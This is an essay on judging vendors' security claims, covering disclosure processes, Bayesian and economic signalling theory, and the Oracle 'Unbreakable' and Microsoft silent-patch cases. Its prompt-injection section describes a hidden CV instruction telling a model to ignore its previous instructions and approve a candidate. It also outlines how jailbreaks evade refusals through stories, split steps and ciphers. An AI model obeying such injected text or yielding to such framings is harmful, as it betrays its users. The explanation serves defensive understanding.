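# How outsiders should read AI developers' statements about unsolved security problems

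## How security flaws are disclosed, and how much a company's statement should count

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a computer system do what its security rules forbid. Software companies have had to discuss vulnerabilities publicly for decades, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now do too. Some say their model resists attack, while others concede that nobody can yet stop a certain kind of attack, or play down a flaw that an outsider has reported. Customers, journalists and regulators can seldom check these statements, because the company holds the code, the test results and the logs. The company also has an interest in what people believe. Readers can still ask how likely the company would have been to make the same statement if it were untrue. To answer that, they need some knowledge of how flaws usually come to light and of what economists and courts have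 learned about statements by interested parties.

### From discovery to installation

A researcher might find that a company's file-sharing program gives out other people's files to anyone who sends it an overlong file name. If she published at once, she would warn customers and criminals on the same day. The usual alternative is coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which she tells the company first and publishes later, usually by an agreed date. CERT/CC is a coordination centre that has done this work since 1988. Its handbook, the *CERT Guide to CVD*, describes the process as gathering information from finders, sharing it among the parties who need it, and telling the public about the flaw and its remedies. CERT/CC divides the life of a flaw into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment.

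A researcher who discovers a security flaw may well know something that the product's maker does not. Once she reports it, the company knows about the flaw while its customers go on using the product unaware of it. Many companies invite such reports through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and some add a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith.

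During validation, the company's engineers reproduce the fault, decide how urgent it is, and learn more about it than the researcher knows. She has seen one symptom from outside, while they can read the source code, find out which other products share the faulty part, and search the logs for signs that somebody used the flaw before she reported it. If the company then calls the flaw minor, it is relying on evidence that nobody else has.

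Remediation means writing and testing a fix. At this stage, only the company knows whether the fix removes the cause or just rejects the particular file name the researcher sent. She can try variations, but she has to guess how the code works because she can't see it.

The company then decides whether to tell the public. The usual way is an advisory, a public notice from the maker that a flaw exists, with the versions affected and what to do. The company chooses the wording and the date, within any deadline the finder has set. It can also ship a silent patch, which fixes a security flaw without publicly disclosing it. A silent patch is more likely to hide the flaw from customers than from attackers, since a skilled attacker can compare the old program with the new one and work out what changed.

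An advisory usually carries a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue used by scanners and security teams. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, gives the first chance to assign a number to the issuer whose remit best covers the product, which is often the product's maker. If the flaw is already public and that issuer declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it decides that it is, it must have another organisation issue a number within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. A researcher is in a weaker position while the flaw is still secret. If the mater decides there is no vulnerability, she has to open a dispute, and MITRE, which assigns numbers as a last resort, doesn't publish records for flaws that aren't yet public.

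The maker's judgment also affects which flaws get a number. The CVE Program recommends public notice and a number when a flaw could cause significant harm, or when anyone besides the maker or the issuer has to act or assess a risk. The file-sharing program runs on customers' own computers, so customers have to act and the recommendation applies. If the company had run the same program as an online service, it could have repaired its own servers without customers installing anything, and the case for a notice would have rested largely on whether the company thought the harm was significant. The leading AI models mostly reach their users as online services. The rules forbid issuers to decide solely on the type of technology, including AI, but they still leave the judgment about harm largely to the maker.

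A short list of CVE numbers is weak evidence that a product is safe. The CVE catalogue includes only flaws that somebody disclosed, so a company that discloses readily will have a longer list than an equally flawed competitor that keeps quiet.

Customers are responsible for the last phase, deployment. Some install the fix within hours, and some never do. A maker that receives data from installed copies of its software can see how many are still vulnerable, but the researcher and the public usually cannot.

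### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Unlike the file-sharing flaw, two kinds of attack on AI systems do not have a cause that an engineer can identify and remove.

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and an AI system that reads it follows them as if they came from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. A candidate adds hidden text to a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. SQL injection is a similar attack on databases, in which an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page and the database carries it out. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's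 text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Developers can lower the risk by training a model to give priority to its proper instructions, marking outside text as data, or trying to detect attacks, but David C thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever remove it. He advises designers to limit what a system can do while it handles a stranger's text, and buyers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

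A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it does what its safeguards should block. The attacker is usually the user. A model that refuses a plain request for malicious software may comply when the user wraps the request in a story, splits it into harmless-looking steps or writes it in a cipher. Developers train the model to refuse using many examples, rather than programming the refusal in a line of code, and the model generalises imperfectly to requests that nobody anticipated. The knowledge needed for the forbidden answer stays in the model. Further training on a newly found jailbreak blocks that wording and some similar ones, but leaves an unknown number of others that still work. Developers often add a safety classifier, a smaller model that screens requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. But a classifier also learns from examples, and a stricter one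 blocks more legitimate questions. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, single techniques that unblock a whole class of forbidden behaviour.

For the file-sharing program, "fixed" has a fairly definite meaning, and the researcher can check by resending her file. Defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks work to varying degrees, so developers quote an attack success rate, the share of attempts (or of targets) on which an attack works. The public catalogue also covers these flaws less well. The CVE Program tells issuers not to count bypassing an inherently imperfect detection technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A safety classifier fits the description of such a technique fairly well, so many jailbreaks may never get a CVE number. Outsiders therefore depend more on what the developer chooses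 to tell them.

### Weighing a statement

How far should such a statement move a listener? Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the answer most simply in terms of odds:

odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the speaker would make the statement if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability that the speaker would make it if the hypothesis is false. Odds of r to 1 correspond to a belief of r/(r + 1), so odds of 1 to 1 are a belief of 50% and odds of 3 to 1 are a belief of 75%.

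Suppose a reader has no idea whether a firm's new defence holds, and so starts at 50%. The firm then calls the defence robust. The reader estimates that such firms say "robust" 90% of the time when a defence holds and 80% of the time when it does not, because their marketing departments write much the same announcement either way. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.80, or 1.125, which moves the odds from 1:1 to 1.125:1. The announcement therefore raises the reader's belief only from 50% to about 53% (1.125/2.125).

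Suppose a firm says that an attack is an unsolved problem. If firms say this 60% of the time when it is true and 2% of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.02, or 30. A reader who initially saw a 50% chance that the problem was unsolved would raise that to 30/31, or about 97%.

These percentages are invented, and for a real company a reader can only estimate them. But the arithmetic shows which estimates need the most care. In the second example, the statement is strong evidence almost entirely because the 2% is so low. If firms had learned that seeming candid wins customers, or that they can excuse a poor product by blaming a hard problem, the figure might be 20%. The ratio would then be 3, and the reader would end at 75%. The result also depends on the starting estimate. With the original ratio of 30, a reader who first thought it only 10% likely that the problem was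 unsolved would end at about 77%.

A reader can also use the same figures to judge a launch that doesn't call the defence robust. If firms use the word 90% of the time when a defence holds and 80% of the time when it does not, they leave it out 10% and 20% of the time. Leaving it out is therefore half as likely when the defence holds as when it does not, so the reader's belief that the defence holds falls from 50% to 33%, a much larger change than the word's presence produces.

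### Talk, cost and silence

Each likelihood ratio depends on how strongly a company's incentives lead it to speak differently when the facts are different. Economists have studied such incentives since the 1970s.

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel studied a sender who knows a fact and sends a message about it to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The sender can send any message without penalty, and nobody can verify it. They showed that the sender in effect divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth.

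A version of their worked example shows why. Suppose the true strength of a defence lies anywhere between 0 and 1, with each value equally likely. The listener wants to guess it correctly, and the firm wants the guess to be 0.1 too high. The listener can't believe an exact figure, because the firm would always inflate it, but can believe two vaguer messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The listener then guesses the middle of the stated interval, 0.15 or 0.65. A firm whose defence has a strength of exactly 0.3 wants a guess of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the messages. Firms with weaker defences prefer the low message and firms with stronger ones prefer the high message, so both messages are honest. If the firm wants the guess to be 0.25 or more too high, no dividing line works and its statements carry no information.

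Talk can convey more when the two sides' interests are closer, and Sobel and Crawford also proved a version of this. At the other extreme, a sender who always wants the same response cannot inform anyone, as *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, notes. A company that wants the customer to buy regardless of how good its defences are is close to that position when it calls them "robust", but a firm that expects to deal with the same customers after a break-in has some reason to avoid overselling.

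Michael Spence had shown earlier, in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), how an informed party can be believed even when interests conflict. In his example, employers cannot see which applicants are more productive. Less productive workers are worth a wage of 1 and more productive workers a wage of 2, but a unit of education costs less productive workers 1 and more productive workers only 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting that much education raises a worker's wage by 1, which is worthwhile for more productive workers, who spend 0.75 on it, but not for less productive workers, who would spend 1.5. Employers can then tell from applicants' education who is more productive, even if the education taught them nothing.

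A firm's spending is better evidence of a strong defence when it would cost a firm with a weak defence more. An expensive advertising campaign costs both firms the same, so it proves little by itself, though a firm that expects its defence to be exposed as weak may not want to pay for one. A large public prize for breaking the defence is stronger evidence, because a firm with a weak defence expects to have to pay it.

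Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum. At one end is cheap talk, in which a speaker can lie without penalty. At the other are models, first developed by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. Company statements fall at various points between the two. A company can be sued over a false figure in a filing to investors, but it will rarely be sued over an adjective in a blog post.

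Grossman and Milgrom concluded that listeners should treat silence as the worst news. In a simple example, each firm holds a certified test score from 1 to 5, with all scores equally likely, and can publish or withhold it but can't forge it. If every firm kept quiet, a listener would guess the average, 3. Firms with a 4 or a 5 would be underestimated, so they publish. The silent firms now hold 1, 2 or 3, so the listener's guess for them drops to 2, and firms with a 3 publish as well. The guess then drops to 1.5, and firms with a 2 publish. Only firms with a 1 stay silent, because they have nothing to gain by publishing.

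The argument assumes the listener knows that the firm has a score. Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), examined what happens when the listener doesn't know this. Some firms have nothing to disclose and no way to prove it, and firms with bad news can hide among them. Suppose that half the firms in the example never took the test. If firms with a 1 or a 2 keep quiet, the listener's best guess for a silent firm is about 2.6. That is higher than their actual scores, so they do keep quiet, while firms with a 3 or more publish. Silence is still bad news, since the average over all firms is 3, but it no longer reveals that a particular firm scored badly.

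Dye's version fits AI security better, because outsiders rarely know whether a developer has tried a particular attack on its own model. When they know that a test took place, they can treat a missing result much as Grossman and Milgrom would. Otherwise they can only lower their estimate somewhat.

All this assumes that listeners reason well. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this assumption with a laboratory game. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not misreport it. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more for higher ones. The game left out Dye's complication, because every receiver knew that the sender had a number. In theory, then, receivers should have guessed 1 whenever the sender stayed silent.

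Senders revealed the favourable numbers and withheld the unfavourable ones. They withheld more when they expected receivers to guess generously, and on average those expectations were accurate. Jin and colleagues also asked receivers what they believed about the hidden numbers, and many were not sceptical enough unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. This is one experiment with an artificial task, and a professional security analyst may do better than its participants. But people who read security announcements get very little such feedback, because most withheld results never surface.

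### Statements against interest

American federal courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Rule 804(b)(3) of the U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* makes an exception for statements against interest when the speaker is unavailable as a witness. The statement must have been so contrary to the speaker's financial or property interests, or so likely to expose the speaker to liability, that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it to be true. In criminal cases, a statement that exposes the speaker to criminal liability also needs corroboration.

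The committee that drafted the rules explained in notes in the U.S. Code (2013) that people do not say things that damage themselves unless they have good reason to think them true. In terms of Bayes' rule, the committee assumed that people are unlikely to make such a statement if it is false. It also recognized that this assumption can fail. A suspect in custody who confesses and names an accomplice may only be trying to please the authorities, while the same words to an acquaintance would easily qualify as a statement against interest.

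The U.S. Supreme Court considered such a case in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a rented car driven by Reginald Harris. Harris admitted carrying the drugs and told an investigator that they belonged to a man named Williamson. When Harris refused to testify at Williamson's trial, the judge let the investigator repeat Harris's whole account to the jury. The majority held that the hearsay exception for self-incriminating statements covers only the remarks that are themselves incriminating, and that a confession doesn't make the statements around it more credible. Justice O'Connor observed that mixing falsehood with truth is one of the most effective ways to lie, especially when the truth is persuasive because it incriminates the liar. Four justices went further and would have excluded everything Harris said. They reasoned that he had been caught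 with the cocaine, so he gave up little by confessing and stood to gain by shifting the blame.

Both points apply to companies. Suppose a developer writes that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection and that its own new model resists it better than any other. The admission may deserve extra credit, but that credit doesn't extend to the claim about the new model. If every competitor has the same weakness and experts already know about it, the developer gives up about as little as Harris did by admitting it, while encouraging customers to blame the technology instead of the vendor. A company gives up much more when it reports a flaw specific to its own product before anyone else has found it.

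Lawyers distinguish this exception from another rule that people often confuse with it. When someone sues a company, Rule 801(d)(2) allows the company's own statements to be used as evidence against it, whether or not they hurt the company when it made them. According to the drafting committee's notes in the U.S. Code, this rule requires no guarantee of trustworthiness. The popular phrase "admission against interest" mixes up the two. Outside court, it is a useful name for a statement that harms the speaker if believed and that listeners therefore trust more.

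### Five questions to ask of a statement

Together, the disclosure process and the theory suggest five things to find out about any company's statement on security.

- What exactly did the company claim? "Robust" commits it to almost nothing. A stated attack success rate, on a named test, against attackers who knew about the defence, commits it to a good deal. Where talk is cheap, vagueness is what one should expect.

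- Who could check it? Anyone with a copy of the file-sharing program can test the fix. A model that runs on the developer's servers can change overnight, and outsiders may have neither the old version to compare nor permission to attack the new one.

- What did the statement cost the speaker? The comparison that matters is with what the same words would have cost had they been false. Lost sales, legal exposure and a prize that someone might claim all count. So does any benefit, since a concession that wins praise for honesty is partly an advertisement.

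- What did the company leave out? An advisory may omit the affected versions, whether anyone had already used the flaw, or the attacks that still worked after the fix. How much to read into a gap depends on whether the company is known to have had the information.

- What came out later? A later break-in, a researcher's paper or a court filing can show whether the statement was true when the company made it. A record of such outcomes lets readers replace invented percentages with rough frequencies. The record is lopsided, though, because a false claim that nobody ever tested looks the same in it as a true one.

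## Oracle's "Unbreakable" campaign, 2001 to 2003

In the autumn of 2001 Oracle, then the second-largest software company in the world, began advertising its newest database software, Oracle9i, as "Unbreakable". Its chief executive, Larry Ellison, promoted the slogan on 12 November at Comdex, a computer trade show in Las Vegas. *Oracle Chief Challenges Hackers* (Niccolai, 2001) reported that he told the audience "You can't break in" and admitted that his staff had asked whether he was crazy. The claim soon appeared on billboards, in magazines and on websites. In January 2002 The Register's *Oracle security claim to be debunked* described an emailed version, which opened with the rise in computer security incidents since 1997 and ended "Oracle9i. Unbreakable. Can't break it. Can't break in."

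"Can't break it" is a claim about reliability, and Ellison had some support for it. Oracle9i could run on a group of servers sharing one database, so that if one server failed, another took over its work. Clustering does not keep out intruders, though, because every server runs the same software. For "Can't break in", Ellison pointed to Oracle's own website, which he said had suffered no downtime despite more than 1,000 attacks a day, but an intruder can copy a database without causing any downtime.

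### Litchfield's findings

On 18 November, six days after the speech, a British security researcher named David Litchfield told Oracle about two flaws in Oracle9i Application Server, the program that connects an Oracle database to the web. One was a buffer overflow, a common programming error in which a program accepts more text than it has room for and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. An attacker who chooses the excess carefully can make the computer run the attacker's commands. In *Buffer Overflow in Oracle 9iAS*, Litchfield (2001) explained that a request for a help page with a very long name would trigger the overflow. The server required a password for its administration pages but not for the help pages. On Windows, the attacker could take complete control of the machine.

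Oracle quickly produced a patch, and Litchfield published his advisory on 20 December, more than a week after its release. By then he had found at least seven more flaws, which Oracle was still working to fix in mid-January. He told The Register that one of the more serious had been in every version of the database server since at least Oracle 8. Litchfield also had a commercial interest, because he had found the flaws while developing an Oracle security scanner that his company, NGSSoftware, was about to sell. But anyone with a copy of the software could test what he said, and Oracle confirmed much of it by issuing fixes.

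Litchfield published the details on 6 February 2002. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Security Flaws Found in Oracle DB, App Server*, the most serious flaw let an outsider read data or run operating system functions without a username or password. Oracle released its own alerts at the same time, credited Litchfield, and said that no customer had reported problems from the bugs. One of Litchfield's new advisories, *Multiple Buffer Overflows in Oracle 9iAS* (2002), listed four more overflows in the component that Oracle had patched in December.

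On 14 March, CERT/CC (2002) collected the findings in advisory CA-2002-08, which covered 19 vulnerabilities. Six were buffer overflows, four were failures to enforce access controls, and eight were insecure default settings, including well-known default passwords. The last was a mishandled web request that could crash the server. CERT/CC wrote that Oracle's patches and workarounds addressed most of the vulnerabilities.

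### What the certificates covered

When critics pointed to these flaws, Oracle's chief security officer, Mary Ann Davidson, answered that the slogan "speaks to" fourteen independent security evaluations that Oracle's database server had passed. She made the same point to Congress in March 2002, testifying that the campaign was based on "information assurance", meaning the confidence a customer can place in a product's security measures (House Armed Services Committee, *Hearings on National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2003*, 2002).

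Oracle had obtained its certificates under several standards, most recently the Common Criteria, which is international. The vendor states what security functions its product has and what threats they address, and a government-approved laboratory checks the product against those claims. The laboratory reviews the architecture, functional specifications, design and testing, and the vendor must fix any vulnerabilities the evaluators find before it gets a certificate. Davidson said an evaluation cost about $500,000, required the work of two employees and took nine months to a year. CRN's *Oracle Exec Clarifies Finer Points of 'Unbreakable' Campaign* reported that Oracle completed its fifteenth evaluation in June 2002, at Evaluation Assurance Level 4. The levels run from 1 to 7 and describe how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product.

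A product can pass and still contain an exploitable flaw, partly because the vendor decides what the laboratory tests. Robert Mines, an executive at the security company Entercept, told the same committee that sophisticated attacks mostly use techniques that no vendor would describe as a security feature. For example, Litchfield's first overflow would let an attacker in through the help pages even if a laboratory had confirmed that the administration pages required a password and rejected wrong ones.

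A subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives heard testimony on security evaluations in September 2003. Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, compared the process to a manufacturer submitting a toaster without a cord and describing it as a device for storing bread. The laboratory certifies that it stores bread safely, and the manufacturer then sells it with a cord. Spafford also said that Microsoft's Windows 2000 had a certificate at the highest level then available, yet had needed nearly 100 security patches since its release. Thompson, another witness, called the evaluations very effective in the right context, but said that removing the security bugs from a complex system would take many orders of magnitude more resources than an evaluation does.

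Witnesses disagreed about how much evaluators find. Christopher Klaus of Internet Security Systems said that his company's evaluation had found no buffer overflows and had not improved its product's security. Davidson, whose company had completed 17 evaluations by then, told the same hearing that finding or preventing a single significant flaw more than paid for an evaluation. Both had something to gain, since Klaus wanted a cheaper process and Oracle stood to win government contracts if agencies enforced a rule, in effect since July 2002, requiring national security systems to use evaluated products. Davidson did acknowledge that evaluations were no "silver bullet" and did not yield perfect products.

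The certificates did not yet cover Oracle 9, the version Oracle was advertising as unbreakable, as Litchfield (2002) observed in *Hackproofing Oracle Application Server*. Davidson said certificates usually arrived up to six months after a product's release, so this delay was normal. Most of the flaws in the CERT/CC advisory were in the application server, and Oracle was only then extending its evaluations from the database to its web-facing products. The older certificates were also limited evidence of security. If any of them covered Oracle 8 or a later version, a laboratory had approved a database containing the long-lived flaw that Litchfield described.

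### What Oracle later meant by "unbreakable"

Davidson became chief security officer in December 2001, after the campaign had started. In *Backing Up Oracle's "Unbreakable" Vow*, Salkever (2002) asked her how Ellison had persuaded her to approve it. She said Ellison had made the decision before she took the job, and that the strongest objections inside Oracle had come from the server technologies group, which included her own team. "But when we thought about it", she went on, "unbreakable" really referred to product assurance. By her account, Oracle chose the slogan first and its engineers worked out an acceptable meaning afterwards. LinuxSecurity's *Oracle's security chief lambastes faulty coding* reports that she later told a conference in Edinburgh that her first reaction had been "What idiot dreamed this up?"

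She kept to the new meaning. *Oracle unshakeable on unbreakable promise* (Chapman, 2003) reported her conceding that absolute security was impossible and saying that "unbreakable" was really about assurance. Litchfield had accepted this explanation when she first gave it, but the security expert Bruce Schneier had not, telling The Register that the word "has a meaning in English". Schneier had the stronger argument, because customers who read "Can't break in" in an advertisement about hacking were unlikely to take it as a reference to laboratory certificates. The new meaning also made the slogan impossible to disprove, since no flaw, however serious, can refute a commitment to assurance.

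Ellison, meanwhile, kept making the literal claim. *A Decade of Oracle Security* (Jericho, 2008), a chronology by a hostile critic, quotes him from a television interview on 26 February 2002, less than three weeks after Litchfield's advisories. He said that nobody had hacked into an Oracle database in ten years, and rejected the idea that anyone can hack into any piece of software. Oracle could not have known that there had been no break-ins, since customers do not detect every break-in or report every one they detect.

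Oracle also cited attacks on its own network, but its executives gave inconsistent figures. Davidson told Chapman that port scans had jumped from 2,000 a week to 30,000 after the launch. A port scan only checks which services a computer offers. The Irish Times' *Oracle's 'unbreakable' boast attracting hackers* quoted Oracle's marketing chief, Mark Jarvis, as saying in December 2001 that *attacks* had risen from 3,000 a week to 30,000. At Comdex, Ellison gave a figure of 1,000 a day, or about 7,000 a week. The executives may have been counting different things at different times, and no outsider could check any of the numbers.

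Even if they were right, they proved little about customers' systems. Jarvis explained that most attackers were trying to exploit Windows flaws, while Oracle's site ran on Unix. The site did use Oracle9i Application Server, where Litchfield had found his first overflow, and that flaw also affected Unix versions. Oracle already had Litchfield's report when Jarvis spoke. The site may have survived because Oracle had protected it early, or because the one person known to have a working attack had reported the flaw instead of exploiting it.

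Oracle deserves some credit for fixing the flaws fairly quickly and acknowledging the researchers who reported them. Litchfield himself called a couple of months "a speedy response" for a database that ran on some sixty operating systems. Davidson argued that the slogan improved Oracle's work by giving developers "something to live up to", since no group wanted to embarrass the company. Every product group had to complete a questionnaire on 15 common security mistakes, including buffer overflows and unchanged default passwords. The flaws that CERT/CC listed do not disprove her argument, because they were in software that Oracle was already selling.

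Later evidence weakens the argument. Jericho quotes a message that Litchfield posted in January 2005, after Oracle had taken eight months to fix another set of flaws. Litchfield wrote that some of the patches blocked only the example attacks he had sent. One of his examples happened to contain a space, so Oracle's patch rejected any input containing a space, although the attack worked just as well without one. This is an angry researcher's account of some of a large company's patches, but it describes the kind of carelessness the slogan was supposed to discourage.

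### What a buyer could have inferred in December 2001

A buyer should have given the slogan almost no weight. Davidson explained why on 15 November, three days after Ellison's speech, when she told a subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives that no vendor will admit to a huge security hole and that "They'll all say that they're secure." If vendors make the same claim whether or not it is true, a buyer learns very little from it. She also said that "there is no bullet proof security", which contradicted the advertisements. Her testimony was better evidence than the advertisements because it went against her employer's sales message and lying to Congress is a crime.

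A boast about a product's security is informative only if the person making it knows how good the product is and expects to suffer if it turns out to be bad. "Unbreakable" was arguably a stronger signal than "secure", because it invited attack and would embarrass the company if it failed. Davidson compared it to painting a bull's-eye on the product. But Oracle's boast seems to have met neither condition. Ellison had overridden the engineers who knew the code, and Jarvis called the campaign the most successful in the company's history, even after the attacks on its website had multiplied.

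A buyer choosing between databases could reasonably have counted the certificates in Oracle's favour. Fourteen evaluations showed that Oracle had repeatedly let outsiders examine its database and had fixed what they found, and Litchfield wrote that Oracle's competitors were far behind. The expense alone is weaker evidence, because an established company can afford an evaluation more easily than a start-up with a safer product. But the certificates were of very little use for judging whether a stranger could break into Oracle9i over the internet, and a buyer who checked the version numbers would have seen that they did not cover Oracle9i.

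Oracle's published patches gave that buyer more direct evidence. By Jericho's count, Oracle fixed 20 vulnerabilities between January and October 2001 and seven more between Ellison's speech and the middle of December. By issuing these fixes, Oracle in effect admitted that its software had exploitable flaws, and Litchfield's advisory of 20 December showed that one of those flaws let a stranger break in. The patches were weaker evidence of whether Oracle was worse than its rivals, a comparison Microsoft later tried to make by counting flaws. The Register judged Oracle's flaws no more numerous or severe than those in other major products.

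A buyer would have learned most from the unpatched flaws, but in December only Oracle and Litchfield knew about them. Oracle had good reason to keep the technical details secret until it had fixes. But it could have stopped telling customers that nobody could break in. It was still emailing them the advertisement in January, when at least seven of the flaws Litchfield had found were unpatched.

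## Microsoft's unannounced security fixes, 2004 to 2011

A buyer who ignored Oracle's slogan could compare how many flaws each database maker had published. Microsoft encouraged this because the list for its own database, SQL Server, was much shorter than Oracle's. But Microsoft was fixing flaws in Windows and other products without ever listing them, and outsiders learned of them only by reverse-engineering its updates.

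### How researchers found the missing flaws

Each month Microsoft released security updates with bulletins that described the flaws and rated their severity. An update replaces some of a program's files. A researcher who has kept the old files can run both versions through a disassembler, which turns a program back into readable machine instructions, and look for differences. If the new version checks the length of a piece of text before copying it and the old one did not, Microsoft's programmers probably fixed a security flaw. The researcher then writes an attack, confirms that it works only on the unpatched version, and checks whether the bulletin mentions the flaw.

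Protas and Manzuik of eEye Digital Security described this method in *Skeletons in Microsoft's Closet*, presented at the Black Hat Europe security conference in 2006. Their opening example was MS04-007, a February 2004 bulletin about how Windows decodes a data format called ASN.1. Microsoft appeared to have fixed one flaw, but the company that discovered it had published two advisories, and somebody had written an attack on a third flaw and sold it privately. Further analysis showed that the update fixed seven flaws.

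Protas and Manzuik also gave newer examples. In MS05-051, an eEye researcher found four new length checks guarding against an overflow that Microsoft had not reported. In MS06-003, an update for Outlook and Exchange, Microsoft reported a flaw in one function but added size checks to many others. An added check does not prove that the old code was exploitable, and Protas and Manzuik called the MS06-003 flaw they demonstrated only "potentially exploitable". eEye also sold software that blocks attacks on unpatched computers, so it benefited when customers stopped trusting Microsoft's bulletins. But anyone with the skill and the files from before and after an update could repeat the comparison.

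Sometimes a silent fix left customers on earlier versions of Windows without one. *Microsoft silently fixes security vulnerabilities* (Manzuik, 2006) quotes Marc Bevand, who described a flaw that Microsoft had found itself and fixed in Windows 2003 but not in earlier versions. Microsoft fixed those versions only after eEye had found the same flaw independently.

### The Exchange update of April 2010

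On 13 April 2010 Microsoft released MS10-024, an update for its Exchange mail server and the Windows mail service. Microsoft said in the title that the flaws "could allow denial of service", meaning an attacker could stop the mail server from working. Nicolás Economou of Core Security Technologies compared the files and found that Microsoft had also fixed two more flaws.

Before a mail server can deliver a message, it has to look up the destination in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses. It puts an ID number in each query so that it can recognise the genuine reply, because a forged one could send traffic to the wrong place. Core Security's *Windows SMTP Service DNS query Id vulnerabilities* (2010) explains that the unpatched service added one to the previous ID each time, which made the next one easy to guess. The service also never checked the ID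 in the reply, so an attacker had to guess only the port, the numbered channel on which the server was waiting.

Core reported the flaws to Microsoft on 28 April. Microsoft replied the next day that the changes had no CVE numbers because they were "defense-in-depth", meaning extra protection. The bulletin passage it quoted described a different change, which made the port harder to guess. Core replied that checking the ID is a basic requirement for any program that looks up DNS names, and that Microsoft itself had treated a related DNS weakness as a vulnerability in 2008. Core had the stronger argument, and its advisory of 4 May gave each flaw a CVE number.

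Core's chief technology officer, Ivan Arce, called the unannounced flaws "more important" than the two that Microsoft had disclosed, according to CWmike's *Security Firm Reveals Microsoft's "Silent" Patches* (2010). Severity scores slightly support his view. On a standard ten-point scale, Acunetix's *Microsoft Windows SMTP Server DNS Spoofing Vulnerability* rates the unannounced pair 6.4, and its *Microsoft Exchange and Windows SMTP Service Denial of Service Vulnerability* rates the announced pair 5.0. The unannounced pair scores higher because forged replies can corrupt data as well as interrupt the service.

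The unannounced flaws also made one of the announced ones easier to exploit. Microsoft had told customers that an attacker could exploit that flaw by setting up a malicious DNS server. Core showed that an attacker could instead forge a reply to a query the mail server had sent to another server. That spring, Core also found an unannounced fix in MS10-028, an update for the diagram program Visio, for a flaw that could let an attacker take control of the computer.

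### Microsoft's policy and its reasons

In April 2006, Mike Reavey of the Microsoft Security Response Center told eWEEK (2006) that Microsoft's policy was to document the existence of flaws it found internally, and the area of the product they affected, but to withhold the details. In 2010 he told reporters, "We don't document every issue found" (quoted in Tenable's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday Roundup*, 2010). The 2010 statement fits eEye's and Core's findings much better than the 2006 one. It was an admission against Microsoft's interest, but it did Microsoft little further harm because Core had already published the evidence.

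Techrights' *Microsoft Finally Admits Numbers of Vulnerabilities It Reports Are Fake* (2010), a hostile commentary, reproduces a news report of the same briefing. At the briefing, Reavey said that Microsoft did not report flaws separately if they had the same severity, attack route and workaround. That rule does not obviously cover MS10-024, where the unannounced flaws let an attacker do something the announced ones did not.

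Microsoft gave its fullest account of these fixes in a February 2011 blog post, *Additional Fixes in Microsoft Security Bulletins*. When an outsider reported a flaw, its engineers searched the same component for similar flaws, which they called variants. They read the source code, checked the database of known bugs, and fuzzed the component, feeding it malformed input to see what broke. The update fixed any variants they found, but the bulletin did not list them. Microsoft said the worst flaw in the update, listed or not, determined the bulletin's severity rating and its Exploitability Index, which rates how easily attackers could use the flaws.

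In the post's one example, the security company Secunia had reported a flaw in Office, and Microsoft's fuzzing found a variant that was slightly easier to exploit. Microsoft changed the Exploitability Index to reflect the variant but did not change the severity rating. In October 2010, after Microsoft had prepared the fix but before it released the update, a CERT/CC researcher reported the same variant. The example supports Microsoft's claim that it counted variants in its ratings, although Microsoft chose the example and outsiders could not check the other cases. It also shows that people outside Microsoft could find the same variants.

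Microsoft gave two reasons for not assigning CVE numbers to variants. The first was that the catalogue covers publicly known flaws, and a flaw that only Microsoft's staff had found was not public. But Microsoft did number flaws that outsiders had reported in confidence, which were not public before the bulletin appeared either, so in practice a flaw's chance of getting a number depended on who had found it. The second, more convincing reason was that if programmers replace every unsafe text-copying command in a component with a safe one, nobody knows how many of the old commands an attacker could have exploited, so there is no exact number of flaws to report.

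### Whom the silence protected

Reavey's main argument in 2006 was that details help attackers. Manzuik told eWEEK that attackers already had the time and resources to compare files, while most companies' IT departments did not. H D Moore founded the Metasploit project, which publishes tools for testing attacks, and clients hired him to break into their systems. He said in *Microsoft silently fixes security vulnerabilities* (2006) that for this work he preferred flaws that the vendor had patched but not announced, because the administrator did not know about them and no security product was likely to recognise the attack.

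In the 2011 post, Microsoft said that it expected researchers to reverse engineer its updates and look for similar flaws, and it searched for variants partly to find them first. Keeping fixes secret may still have hindered less skilled attackers, who can follow a published description but cannot read machine code. But Microsoft could have said that a flaw existed, where it was and how serious it was without explaining how to exploit it. Reavey had described roughly that policy in 2006.

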